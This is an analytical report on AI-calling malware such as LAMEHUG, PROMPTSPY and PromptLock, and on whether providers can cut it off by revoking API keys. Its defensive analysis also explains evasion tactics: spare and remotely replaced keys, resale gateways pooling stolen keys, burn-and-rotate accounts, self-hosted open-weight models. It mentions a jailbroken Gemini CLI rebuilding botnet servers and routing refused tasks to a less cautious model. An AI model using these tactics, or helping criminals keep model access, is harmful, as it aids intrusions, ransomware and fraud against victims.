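| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrote the malware to disguise it (auxiliary) | Google disabled the associated assets | New disguises | Installed copies and their attempts to spread |
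| HONESTCUE | Wrote the second stage (essential) | None specific to this malware | Attacks on machines that haven't yet received the code | Final payloads already on a machine |
| MalTerminal | Wrote ransomware or a reverse shell (essential) | None reported | All new malicious code | Damage from code already supplied, if anyone ever used it |
| SesameOp | Carried commands and results, without a model (essential) | OpenAI disabled one key and its account | Commands and results sent through OpenAI | Web shells and tampered programming tools |

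## Do spare keys and remote key updates defeat revocation?

Revoking a key does much less to stop malware that has another one. A malware author who expects to lose a key can build in spares or a way to receive new keys after installation. LAMEHUG apparently had spares, and PROMPTSPY can receive new keys.

### LAMEHUG's 270 keys

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government officials. According to The Hacker News, the emails came from compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials. The attached ZIP file contained the LAMEHUG malware. Some versions posed as AI image generators, and another opened a decoy PDF. In the background, the malware sent Hugging Face two fixed prompts, one for commands that would collect information about the machine and one for commands that would copy documents. CERT-UA linked the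 campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes it to APT28 without that reservation.

The security company Cato Networks published the only count of LAMEHUG's keys. In *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, Simonovich (2025) estimates that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face tokens (API keys). He doesn't explain how the malware selected a key or whether every copy carried all of them. He lists four files, so if all the keys came from those, at least one file held about 68 or more.

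Nobody seems to have confirmed the figure independently. The Hacker News repeats it and credits Cato. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro name LAMEHUG as a notable case in the summary of their talk, but don't say how many keys it had.

Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* leaves open whether LAMEHUG carries a key or registers for one while running, because the security company Splunk reported no embedded credentials. That is weak evidence against embedded keys, since Splunk's analysis doesn't discuss how the malware identified itself to Hugging Face. Simonovich examined the same four files, and his count of the keys is better evidence, though he doesn't show the keys or where he found them.

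The keys' origin is also uncertain. Google thinks they were probably stolen, and an attacker could have found that many in public. SecurityWeek reports that the startup Lasso found more than 1,600 valid Hugging Face keys in code repositories, in research that began in November 2023. That is about six times as many as LAMEHUG used. Hugging Face said at the time that it was working with GitHub to keep valid keys out of public repositories, according to TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*. Nobody has published evidence that LAMEHUG's keys came from such leaks. Intezer points instead to Hugging Face's free accounts, which don't require a credit card. If the keys were stolen, revoking them could break the software of up to 270 customers.

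None of Cato, Google and Splunk reports that Hugging Face revoked the keys. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says that AI services could have cut off LAMEHUG and similar campaigns if the campaigns had persisted, which suggests that Wiz did not know of any service doing so. Splunk's researchers captured the model's answers to LAMEHUG's prompts, so the prompts still worked at the time of their tests, but the researchers may have used their own key.

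### How much do the spares help?

Suppose malware has N keys, and each has probability q of failing by a given date. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so losing one key doesn't make losing another more likely. All N keys then fail with probability q^N, and at least one survives with probability 1 − q^N. The table uses invented values of q.

| Chance that any one key fails | At least one survives, 1 key | 10 keys | 270 keys |
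|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99.9999% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 24% |

If each of 270 keys has a 95% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a million. Even 90 keys would give a 99% chance that at least one still works.

These figures assume that the malware tries its keys in turn until one works. If it instead picks one key at random and gives up if the provider refuses that key, each request has a 5% chance of success, however many keys the malware has.

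The bigger problem is the assumption that keys are revoked independently. Someone who has the malware file can read all the keys in it and send Hugging Face a single list, so one report can get them all revoked on the same day. The assumption would be reasonable if 270 owners each had to notice a strange charge and revoke their own key.

To include this possibility, let c be the probability that somebody reports the whole list and the provider revokes every key on it. The chance that at least one key survives is then (1 − c)(1 − q^N). If c is 0.9 and q is 0.95, 270 keys give the attacker a 10% chance of keeping one. Another thousand keys wouldn't raise that chance, because they would be on the same list.

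The attacker can't easily avoid revocation by adding more keys to the malware file. The extra keys may make the malware easier to notice, since a program with dozens of keys would stand out. The provider can also connect the keys without having the file. Once Hugging Face knows that one key is sending LAMEHUG's two prompts, it can look for other keys sending the same prompts.

Researchers already report leaked keys in bulk. Truffle Security scanned a large amount of AI training data and shared the results with Hugging Face before publishing them. It says it works with vendors to get exposed keys revoked. But a bulk revocation has to be nearly complete. If the provider had only a 1% chance of missing each of LAMEHUG's keys, there would be a 93% chance that at least one still worked. A provider can avoid most of these misses by checking every key on the list against its own records, but the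 list won't include keys from a version of the malware that nobody has captured. Google found newer samples of LAMEHUG with changes to the code, but doesn't report whether they carried new keys.

LAMEHUG's spare keys probably protect it against owners who revoke keys one by one, but not against a provider that gets the whole list and revokes every key. Cato and Google describe no way for the attackers to send new keys to installed copies, so those copies would then permanently lose access to the model.

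That may not have helped many victims. LAMEHUG needs only two useful answers per machine and requests them soon after the victim opens the file. Cato published its count 13 days after CERT-UA received the first reports, and people who were going to open the attachment had presumably done so by then. The Hacker News reported that it wasn't known how well the attack had worked.

The attackers could also have repaired the malware without new keys. Wiz points out that they could have generated the commands in advance and put them in the file. That would probably have worked better, because they could have tested the commands first. Revocation might therefore end one version of LAMEHUG and encourage the attackers to release a more reliable one.

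### PROMPTSPY's replaceable key

LAMEHUG's spare keys are vulnerable to revocation because they are all in the malware file, whereas PROMPTSPY's operator can keep spare keys on his own computer and reveal only one at a time.

The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY in February 2026 and found that the malware's main purpose is to give its operator live remote control of the victim's phone. PROMPTSPY doesn't need Gemini for remote control, but uses it to stop the phone from closing the malware. Android phones let users lock an app in the list of recent apps, but the steps differ between manufacturers. PROMPTSPY therefore repeatedly queries Gemini for where to tap until a response confirms that the app is locked.

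According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the malware uses the default credentials in its code only to get started, and the operator can then use the command-and-control channel to replace both the Gemini key and the address of the server that relays the remote-control session.

Google's explanation, that the developers were preparing for blocked keys and servers, is plausible, but they could have had other reasons. An operator can also use the channel to replace a key that has run out of credit. And a key sent later isn't in the file, so researchers searching uploaded samples won't find it.

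A researcher can still get a new key by running the malware, because the operator has to send the key to every infected phone, and one of those phones may be a test device. PROMPTSPY encrypts its messages with a fixed encryption key stored in its code, so an analyst can probably read them. A researcher who kept a copy running could then report each new Gemini key soon after it arrived, unless the operator became suspicious and stopped sending keys to that phone.

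According to ESET, the model and the prompt are fixed in the code, so the operator can't replace them remotely. Google also found a fixed prompt and a named model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although the malware adds the goal of each task separately. Google could therefore refuse requests that contain the prompt's exact wording, whatever key they use, and the operator would have to install a new version on each phone to get around the filter. This would hardly affect anyone else, but a broader filter against controlling phones with Gemini would also block legitimate automation tools.

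### A race between revoking and replacing

If Google keeps revoking PROMPTSPY's keys and the operator keeps replacing them, the outcome depends on who is faster. Let L be the mean key lifetime and R the mean replacement time, from the moment a key stops working until the installed copies have a new one. Over a long period, the malware has a working key for a share of the time

A = L / (L + R).

Engineers call the share of time that the malware has a working key its availability. For example, if each key lasts 8 hours and the operator needs 1 hour to replace it, the malware has a working key for 8 of every 9 hours, or about 89% of the time.

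| Mean key lifetime (L) | R = 6 minutes | R = 1 hour | R = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 8 hours | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 30 minutes | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published L or R for PROMPTSPY. Three weeks is roughly how long the ShinyHunters suspects used their stolen key. If the provider takes that long to revoke a key, revocation barely interrupts the malware, even if the operator needs a whole day to replace the key. To keep the malware without a key more than half the time, the provider has to revoke each key in less time than the operator takes to replace it.

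The six-minute figure comes from a server replacement. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a criminal who controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. When firewalls and antivirus software began blocking his connections, he had Google's command-line AI agent set up a new command-and-control server, which took six minutes. But he had already prepared a migration guide, and some traffic kept going to the old server until the agent found the problem. Sending a new key over a working channel should be simpler than moving a server, so six minutes seems feasible for an attentive operator, though one who checks his malware once a day would take much longer.

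The technical delay in revocation hardly mattered when a key lasted three weeks, but it becomes important when keys are revoked and replaced quickly. Even if Google detected every new PROMPTSPY key immediately, the malware would have a working key 21% of the time, assuming the median delay of 16 minutes that Leon measured for deleted keys and a replacement time of one hour. With the newer Gemini keys' one-minute delay, the share would fall below 2%. Google may be able to block a key faster than an owner can delete it, which would lower both figures.

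Faster revocation also means the attacker needs more keys. When replacing a revoked key takes an hour, he needs one or two keys a month if each lasts three weeks, 80 if each lasts eight hours, and 480 if each lasts half an hour. Whether he can get 480 keys a month depends on the supply of stolen keys and new accounts.

### What the availability figure leaves out

The formula assumes that the malware has one key at a time and that L and R stay constant. An operator could send several keys at once, or have the next one ready before the first fails, which would reduce R to almost zero. Google might also revoke keys faster once it has seen the malware's prompt a few times. Phones that are switched off or offline receive their new keys late.

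The formula also treats every hour without a key as equally harmful to the attacker. PROMPTSPY needs Gemini mainly right after installation, to lock itself in the list of recent apps, and the lock survives a restart. With an availability of 0.33 and a constant replacement time of one hour, PROMPTSPY would have to wait at most an hour for a key on a phone infected during an outage. The victim might close the app before then, but lower availability would mostly delay PROMPTSPY rather than stop it.

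An outage would matter more if the operators used Gemini for longer tasks. ESET says the malware uses Gemini only for the lock, whereas Google thinks the developers designed the component to carry out many kinds of tasks on the phone. An operator who relied on Gemini to navigate banking apps all day, for example, would lose that help during every outage.

Availability also doesn't measure what the operator can do without a key, such as record the screen or use invisible overlays to block the malware's removal.

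Nobody has published a real case of defenders revoking keys while malware operators switch to spares or send out new ones. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY but doesn't report whether the operators sent out a new key. ESET had not seen the malware on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept, though it also found a website that had probably distributed it. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, called comparable malware "mostly experimental" in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026).

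### Cutting the channel as well as the key

For LAMEHUG, the provider should extract every key from every known sample, revoke them all together, and then look for other keys that send the same prompts. Revoking each key only when its owner complains would be nearly useless if the malware tries its keys in turn.

Defenders can also target the servers that receive the stolen documents. Simonovich identified two destinations, a server and a compromised website, and Splunk found the login details for the server in the malware's code. Shutting down both would stop those versions from delivering stolen documents even if Hugging Face kept answering their requests. Google reports that newer samples use a different command-and-control method, so defenders would have to repeat the work for each version.

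Revoking PROMPTSPY's key is worth doing because it takes little effort, but shutting down the command-and-control channel matters far more. As long as the channel works, the operator can replace the key. If defenders shut the channel down first, availability falls to zero once Google revokes the last key he sent. Shutting it down would also end his remote control of the phone, which helps the victim more than anything Google can do to the key.

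The order matters because PROMPTSPY's operator can use a working channel to change more than the key. If Google revokes the key first, this warns the operator, who may be able to move the infected phones to a new server before anyone blocks the old one. The dental clinic's attacker moved while his old server was still running, which may be why he kept control of all the infected machines. ESET found the command-and-control server's address hardcoded in PROMPTSPY, and neither ESET nor Google describes a backup address, so phones that suddenly lose contact may have no way to find a new server.

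Google can't shut down that server itself, because it runs on Amazon's hosting service, according to ESET. But the operators also use Google's app notification service, Firebase Cloud Messaging, which lets them restart the malware on an inactive phone. Google could close the Firebase project behind those messages while Amazon takes the server offline, and then revoke the Gemini key.

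## Where do replacement keys and accounts come from?

An operator whose keys each last half an hour needs about 480 a month. He can steal them, create them on accounts he opens himself, or buy access from someone who has done either. Each revocation sets him back less if replacements are cheaper and faster to get.

Most of the evidence about this supply concerns attackers' use of models in general, such as asking for help with a break-in. Some buyers aren't attackers. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* mentions people writing school essays and people in Russia, Iran and China getting around national bans on ChatGPT.

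Only two cases seem to involve malware that calls a model. One is LAMEHUG, which probably ran on stolen Hugging Face keys. The other comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking*, a study that Google and Mandiant published in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, an attacker with stolen cloud access installed a backdoor, a program that gives its operator continuing control of a machine. The backdoor queried an "upstream" model to work through its instructions and then ran commands locally. The same attacker had set up public gateways that offered several companies' models under an invented brand name. The backdoor may have reached its model through one of these gateways, but TechRadar doesn't say whether it did, whose key it used, or whether anyone revoked that key.

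### Stolen company credentials

Google saw only a few LLMjacking incidents at the start of 2026. Later in the year, its adviser Jamie Collier described a real "ecosystem", according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* ("Somebody is using AI at your company's expense"). Mandiant's cases came from finance, retail, technology and transport companies on both sides of the Pacific.

Some thieves use API keys that developers have published by mistake. More often they get in with a stolen cloud credential, as Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* explains. That is worse for defenders, because the thieves can often use the credential to create new API keys. A group that Google calls UNC6993 got in through the key of a misconfigured service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. The group then tried to create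 more API keys and switch on more services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Even a company that doesn't use AI can become a source of keys. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attackers turned on AI services that were off when they broke in.

Another attacker in the study continuously created and deleted short-lived service accounts, which TechRadar quotes Google as calling "burn and rotate". He did this to get around rate limits, but it would also make revocation less effective, because he would probably have deleted an account by the time the owner found and disabled it. The owner therefore has to remove the access that lets him create accounts.

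Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a similar case from May 2026, which the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The cloud service at first blocked the attacker from using its models. He obtained temporary credentials, gave himself more permissions and completed the service's sign-up requirements. He then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A rate limit eventually slowed him down, but no owner could have noticed the break-in and revoked anything in that time.

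Attackers have also begun to automate the theft itself. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google also found an exposed server with a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Google doesn't say how many of these were keys for models. If an invented figure of 2% were working keys for the provider the malware calls, that server would hold about a month's supply for the operator who needs 480.

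The evidence here describes malware stealing keys more often than using them. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some credential-stealing programs now look for the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. The criminal group UNC6780 sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. In March 2026 the same group claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, software that many companies use to run their own gateways. A gateway holds keys for several providers, so Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this compromise could have exposed many AI credentials.

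Even a lone criminal can keep replacing his API keys if he has a stock of stolen ones. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who had Google's Gemini rotate his stolen keys, write his posts and set up his servers.

A stolen key can also last a long time, because even heavy use doesn't guarantee that its owner will react quickly. An attacker found an exposed control page for an AI agent belonging to METR, a research organization that tests AI models, and got the agent to reveal its API key. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, he used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits that METR valued at about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR said the credits "would have been worth" that much, which may mean that it wasn't paying the normal price and didn't see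 an alarming bill.

Companies may also not know what a normal AI bill looks like. According to LB.ua, John Hultquist of Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that now is the best time for hackers to get into companies' accounts, because companies are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use.

### Accounts opened in bulk

An attacker who opens his own accounts doesn't have to worry about an owner noticing the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that hackers linked to China tried a publicly available script for registering premium accounts. The script is supposed to handle the whole process, including the puzzles and text-message codes that providers use to block automated sign-ups. Google doesn't say how many accounts, if any, the hackers got. It says other such tools can exploit the free credit that providers give new customers.

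Free credit is a poor basis for a resale business but might be enough for malware. A dropper that sends the model one yes-or-no question per machine could run on very little credit. According to Infor.pl, Collier told journalists that criminals won't pay much for a private AI account but will pay for a company's, probably because a company's account allows far more use. This kind of malware doesn't need that much, so the cheapest accounts on the market may be enough.

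Suspending accounts that an attacker opened harms no innocent customer, so the provider can act on weaker evidence than it would need for stolen accounts, and it can suspend a whole batch once it has worked out that the same person opened them.

Attackers have kept up very large operations despite this. Google says that people regularly try to copy its models by collecting huge numbers of answers to train their own, and Mitchell reports that some of these campaigns involved more than 100 million prompts. The attackers hid where the prompts came from by using fraudulent accounts, stolen credentials and intermediary servers, and malware would need only a tiny fraction as many prompts.

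### Gateways that pool and resell access

Most criminals who want a model can buy access instead of stealing keys or registering accounts themselves. Google found that some criminals break into companies and others run what it calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. Help Net Security reports that one thief registered a web address resembling that of a victim's internal machine and used it to channel the company's AI access into a resale service.

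When malware uses a gateway, a request takes a detour:

1. The malware sends its prompt to the gateway's address, with a credential that the gateway's operator issued.
2. The gateway checks that credential, records the use and removes it from the request.
3. It attaches a key from its own pool and forwards the prompt to the provider.
4. The provider sees a request from the gateway's address, under a key that belongs to some company or to a fraudulent account, and sends the answer back to the gateway.
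5. The gateway passes the answer on to the malware.

The provider never sees the infected machine's address and can't easily tell which requests under one key come from the same customer. But it sees the prompt, so it can still refuse a request based on the prompt's content. If it revokes the key instead, the malware may not even detect a failure.

A gateway removes the main weakness of a hardcoded key. Malware that carries a gateway's credential can keep working through any number of key revocations, even if it can't receive updates, because the gateway's operator replaces the keys on the server. The malware's author gets much of what PROMPTSPY's operators get from their command-and-control channel without having to build one. Nobody seems to have published a case of malware that works this way, except possibly the backdoor in Google's study.

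Whoever runs the gateway then decides whether to revoke the malware's own credential. A company that finds malware using its gateway will presumably want to cut it off. A criminal reseller would lose a paying customer by doing so, so he has little reason to act on a complaint, and there may be no way to send him one. He might still drop a customer whose prompts keep getting his keys revoked, since every lost key also affects his other customers.

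It isn't always clear who controls a gateway, either. In one of Mandiant's cases, an attacker used a flaw in a company's LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Risky Bulletin's *malicious llm proxy routers found in the wild* reports that researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up 20 vulnerable gateways, which then attracted more than 400 sessions. Malware authors are at risk too, because whoever controls a gateway can read the prompts that pass through it and change the answers. If their malware runs whatever commands it receives, a reseller could run its own commands on the infected machines.

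### What Jet Night's outages show

Google attributes Jet Night's outages to revoked keys. The outages are some of the little evidence that revocation hurts a business designed to keep operating when its keys are revoked.

The explanation is plausible because Jet Night's suppliers use keys in a way that is easy to notice. One of them was the thief who made over 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or more than 17 a second. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to cover his victim's bill, which fits Google's view that Jet Night can profit only with stolen keys.

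The outages also suggest that Jet Night was relying on a few large company accounts at a time. If it had spread its traffic evenly over hundreds of unrelated keys, customers would hardly have noticed when one owner revoked a key. Dark Reading describes more careful gateway operators, who spread their customers' requests over dozens or even hundreds of credentials so that no single owner sees unusual use. One of these gateways held 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. Revocation by owners would probably hurt a gateway like that much less, because fewer owners would notice anything.

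But Google only infers the cause of the outages. Jet Night could also have reached its victims' spending limits, run into rate limits or had an ordinary technical fault. Help Net Security doesn't report how many outages there were or how long they lasted, so we can't tell what share of the time a subscriber had a working model.

A malware operator who used a service like Jet Night wouldn't have to find new keys himself, but he would be sharing keys with customers who use them heavily, and heavy use gets keys revoked. A dropper that sends a page of text per machine might keep its own stolen key for months. On Jet Night it could lose access within hours because of other customers' use, and its operator would have to wait for the reseller to find another victim.

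### Do rising prices mean that enforcement is working?

Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes silver.inc, a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 providers' models. Its supply came from AI servers that companies had left open to the internet, some without any authentication, so there wasn't always a key to revoke. Resellers advertise large discounts, and the Financial Times reported the largest, according to LB.ua's summary.

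| Seller | Advertised price | Legitimate price |
|---|---|---|
| Jet Night | About $60 a month, supposedly unlimited | $100 to $250 a month for a comparable plan |
| silver.inc | 40% to 60% below the normal price | Varies by provider |
| Underground markets that Google watches | Up to 97% below the normal price | Up to $200 a month for the top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions |

Some sellers also offer "guaranteed access", meaning they replace an account for free if the provider blocks it. This offer suggests that blocking happens often enough to worry buyers, and that replacements cost the sellers little. Under such a guarantee, the seller pays for the replacement and the attacker loses only the time until it arrives. LB.ua doesn't report how long that takes.

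According to Biometric Update, Google reported in September 2026 that the average advertised price of an AI account had more than doubled during the year. This would be encouraging if providers had caused it by making accounts harder to get.

Demand seems the more likely explanation. If suspensions and stricter registration checks had mainly reduced the supply, there should be fewer accounts for sale. Google saw more sellers as well as more buyers, as usually happens when demand rises. Attackers also have good reason to want these accounts. Help Net Security reports that Google calls the cost of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI.

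Faster suspension alone might lower the price of each account, because someone willing to pay $20 for an account that lasts a month shouldn't pay more than about $10 for one that lasts two weeks. The price would go up only if the seller promised replacements and charged for the risk, or if providers made accounts harder to open or steal.

Enforcement can also create demand for stolen access. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some thieves sold access to people a model provider had banned. An attacker who loses an account every week has to buy a new one every week, which would look like growing demand even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

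The average price may also have risen because sellers are offering different products. According to Mitchell, demand has risen sharply for coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin, as well as for Claude and Gemini. Advertised prices may also differ from what buyers paid. Separating the effect of enforcement from that of demand would require published data on how many accounts criminals buy and how long each one lasts.

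The price of a replacement matters to a malware operator only when revocation is already fast. At the largest advertised discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6. If every replacement costs that much, an operator whose keys last three weeks spends $6 to $12 a month, and doubling the price makes no difference to him. If his keys last half an hour and the malware runs continuously, he spends $8,640 a month. Doubling the price brings that to $17,280, which might be too much for a small fraud but not for a state.

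This calculation probably makes replacement look too easy, because a chatbot subscription usually doesn't include an API key, and malware needs an interface it can call automatically. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes gateway software that lets other programs use pooled accounts as they would an ordinary API. An attacker therefore needs to run such a gateway or buy access through one.

### Storm-2139: removing the supplier

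Microsoft has tried to shut down a reseller as well as revoke its keys. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using API keys stolen from its customers to reach Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Some members of the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, built the tools and others sold access. Buyers used that access to make harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The business resembled an LLM Mixer, though the case wasn't about malware.

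Microsoft revoked the group's access and, in December 2024, sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the service. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whom it didn't name, and was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign law enforcement.

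Seizing the website could affect all of the group's customers at once, regardless of which stolen keys still worked. It also made the members distrust each other, which revoking keys is unlikely to do. But about five months passed between Microsoft's discovery and its lawsuit, and the trade as a whole kept growing. A year after the court unsealed the case, silver.inc was selling access from servers in the Netherlands. Its hosting company had already received thousands of abuse reports, and if it ignores those, it may also be slow to obey a foreign court.

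Legal action of this kind might work better against malware than it did against the trade. A person who loses his reseller can sign up with another the same day, but an installed program can't switch if the reseller's address is hardcoded and the program has no way to receive a new one.

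## Which malware can revocation not reach?

An attacker can build malware that uses a language model without a key from him. He can run an open-weight model himself, send requests to a model server that someone has left open to the internet, or use an AI tool that the victim has already installed and signed in to. In the first two cases, no provider has a key to revoke. In the third, the provider can revoke the victim's credential, but this cuts off the victim. Each option has drawbacks for the attacker, which helps explain why most of the known programs still call a hosted model.

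Malware that only imitates model traffic has no key to revoke. Akamai found a program that sends requests to an address resembling a model's. The requests contain no API key or model name because the address belongs to the attacker's own server.

### PromptLock and its separate model server

ESET (2025) announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET hadn't seen it in any attack. On 3 September 2025, it added a correction because researchers had told it that PromptLock closely resembled their own prototype. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers worked at New York University and had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during testing. ESET found it there without knowing its origin. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that the program came from NYU.

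*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) explains that PromptLock contains instructions in ordinary English rather than finished ransomware. It sends these to a model one task at a time. The model writes code for the task, PromptLock runs it, and the model checks the result and flags any errors for correction. In this way the program surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to copy, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that mentions what it found.

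PromptLock can also use a commercial service, but Raz and colleagues tested it only with open-weight models, partly because they expected providers to block requests related to ransomware and then revoke the key or suspend the account. The prospect of revocation may influence criminals' choice of model less, since a criminal using a stolen key, unlike a university team, doesn't risk losing an account in their own name.

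In the NYU experiments, PromptLock's model ran on a separate computer, which the simulated victims reached over a local network. ESET's description of PromptLock as using its model "locally" could suggest that the model ran on the victim's machine. The simulated victims had 4 or 8 GB of memory. The computer running the model had 500 GB and two graphics processors (GPUs), chips suited to the calculations a model needs, each with another 45 GB of its own.

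Raz and colleagues point out that in a real attack, the model could run on the attacker's command-and-control server. No provider could then revoke access to it, not even OpenAI, which developed both of the models in the experiment.

But the malware would still depend on a server. If the server's address is hardcoded in the malware and the hosting company takes the server offline, every installed copy loses the model at once, much as it would after a revocation. The switch probably still helps the attacker, because a model provider may be watching for misuse, while a hosting company may ignore complaints. He does have to pay for the GPUs, though, and his traffic is somewhat easier to notice, because a connection to an unknown server looks more unusual than one to OpenAI or Google. The program that Akamai found seems to be an attempt to make that traffic look ordinary again.

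### Why malware doesn't bring its own model

Malware that ran its model on the victim's machine wouldn't need a server for it, so nobody outside could cut the model off. The main obstacle is the model's size. A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, multiplied by the space each one takes up. LAMEHUG's model has 32 billion parameters, which would fill 64 GB at two bytes each, or 16 GB if compressed to half a byte each. By comparison, the PromptLock program is about 10 MB.

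The table compares the two models that Raz and colleagues tried, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They ran each model 10 times on each of three kinds of machine: a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The download times are calculated for a connection of 100 megabits per second.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
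| File size | About 14 GB | About 65 GB |
| Download time | 19 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Sensitive files correctly identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs in which it extracted the files' contents | 90% to 100%, depending on the machine | 10% to 40% |
| Runs in which encryption worked (company server only) | 80% | 90% |

Neither model would fit in the memory of the simulated victims. A computer can run a model larger than its memory by repeatedly reading parts of it from the disk, but this is very slow. Even a model that fits runs slowly without a good GPU. LAMEHUG needs two short answers, so its author might accept a wait of several minutes. PROMPTSPY has to find out where to tap while the victim may be using the phone, so it can't wait that long.

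Running the model on the victim's computer would also make the malware easier to notice. The victim might see a full disk or a computer that has suddenly become slow. A company's monitoring might detect a download of many gigabytes, whereas a request to a hosted model is only a page of text.

Much smaller models would fit on most machines, but they generally write worse code, and nobody is there to fix that code when the malware runs. The experiment showed some of this drop in quality, since the smaller of its two models made more coding mistakes and needed more rounds of correction, especially when writing the encryption code.

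The larger model identified sensitive files more accurately than the smaller one, but it often refused to extract their contents, citing its policies. The prompts used no special tricks to get around refusals. Each contained one task that looked legitimate, and the models were never given the whole plan. An attacker could presumably use the smaller model for the steps that the larger one refuses, since both are free to download.

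These success rates are probably higher than a criminal would get. Each simulated machine held only 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive, and the experiment did not include evading security software. The researchers also did not test whether the victim's machine could run the model. That seems to be the harder problem, and Unit 42 found that attackers still have serious trouble with it.

### Running a model on stolen computers

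Some attackers get around the hardware problem by using a victim's cloud account, which may give them access to powerful GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, of using open-weight models inside cloud environments the group had already broken into. This would keep the group's prompts away from commercial providers' monitoring.

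IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* ("Google warns of autonomous AI attacks") gives a slightly different reason, which is that the group wanted to get around commercial providers' blocks. If providers had already blocked the group, revocation presumably worked well enough to make it look for an alternative, but if the group only wanted to avoid monitoring, it may never have lost a key.

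None of these accounts mentions malware calling the models. The operators may have wanted only a private assistant for their break-ins. But a program elsewhere in the victim's network could send requests to such a model, and the traffic might never leave the victim's systems.

The victim pays for the computing, so the main risk to the attacker is discovery. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, notes that research organizations already use a lot of computing power, so they may overlook an extra AI workload. UNC6508 has targeted academic, medical and military research in North America, and some of its earlier break-ins went undetected for more than a year.

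Cloud companies limit how many GPUs a customer can use, which gives them a chance to notice an intruder. SecurityBrief US describes one who got into a company's cloud through an exposed GitHub credential and started up machines there. He then had to seek a higher GPU limit to keep his AI workloads running. A cloud company could reasonably question such a request from a customer who has never needed GPUs.

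Revoking the stolen cloud credential isn't enough once the model is running. Ticong warns that resetting a password doesn't remove workloads or settings an intruder created earlier. Unlike a hosted model, a model on a rented machine can keep responding until somebody shuts the machine down, so the victim has to find the machine as well as close the account the intruder used.

### Does malware need the best models?

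An attacker who runs his own model is limited to open-weight models, and the strongest models are still closed, available only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

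AISI arrived at this by finding the older closed model that each open one matched. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, on a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

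DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading cyber model even when it came out. So "four to seven months" understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags on long attacks. However, AISI treats results from the simulated networks as weaker evidence than results from short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks.

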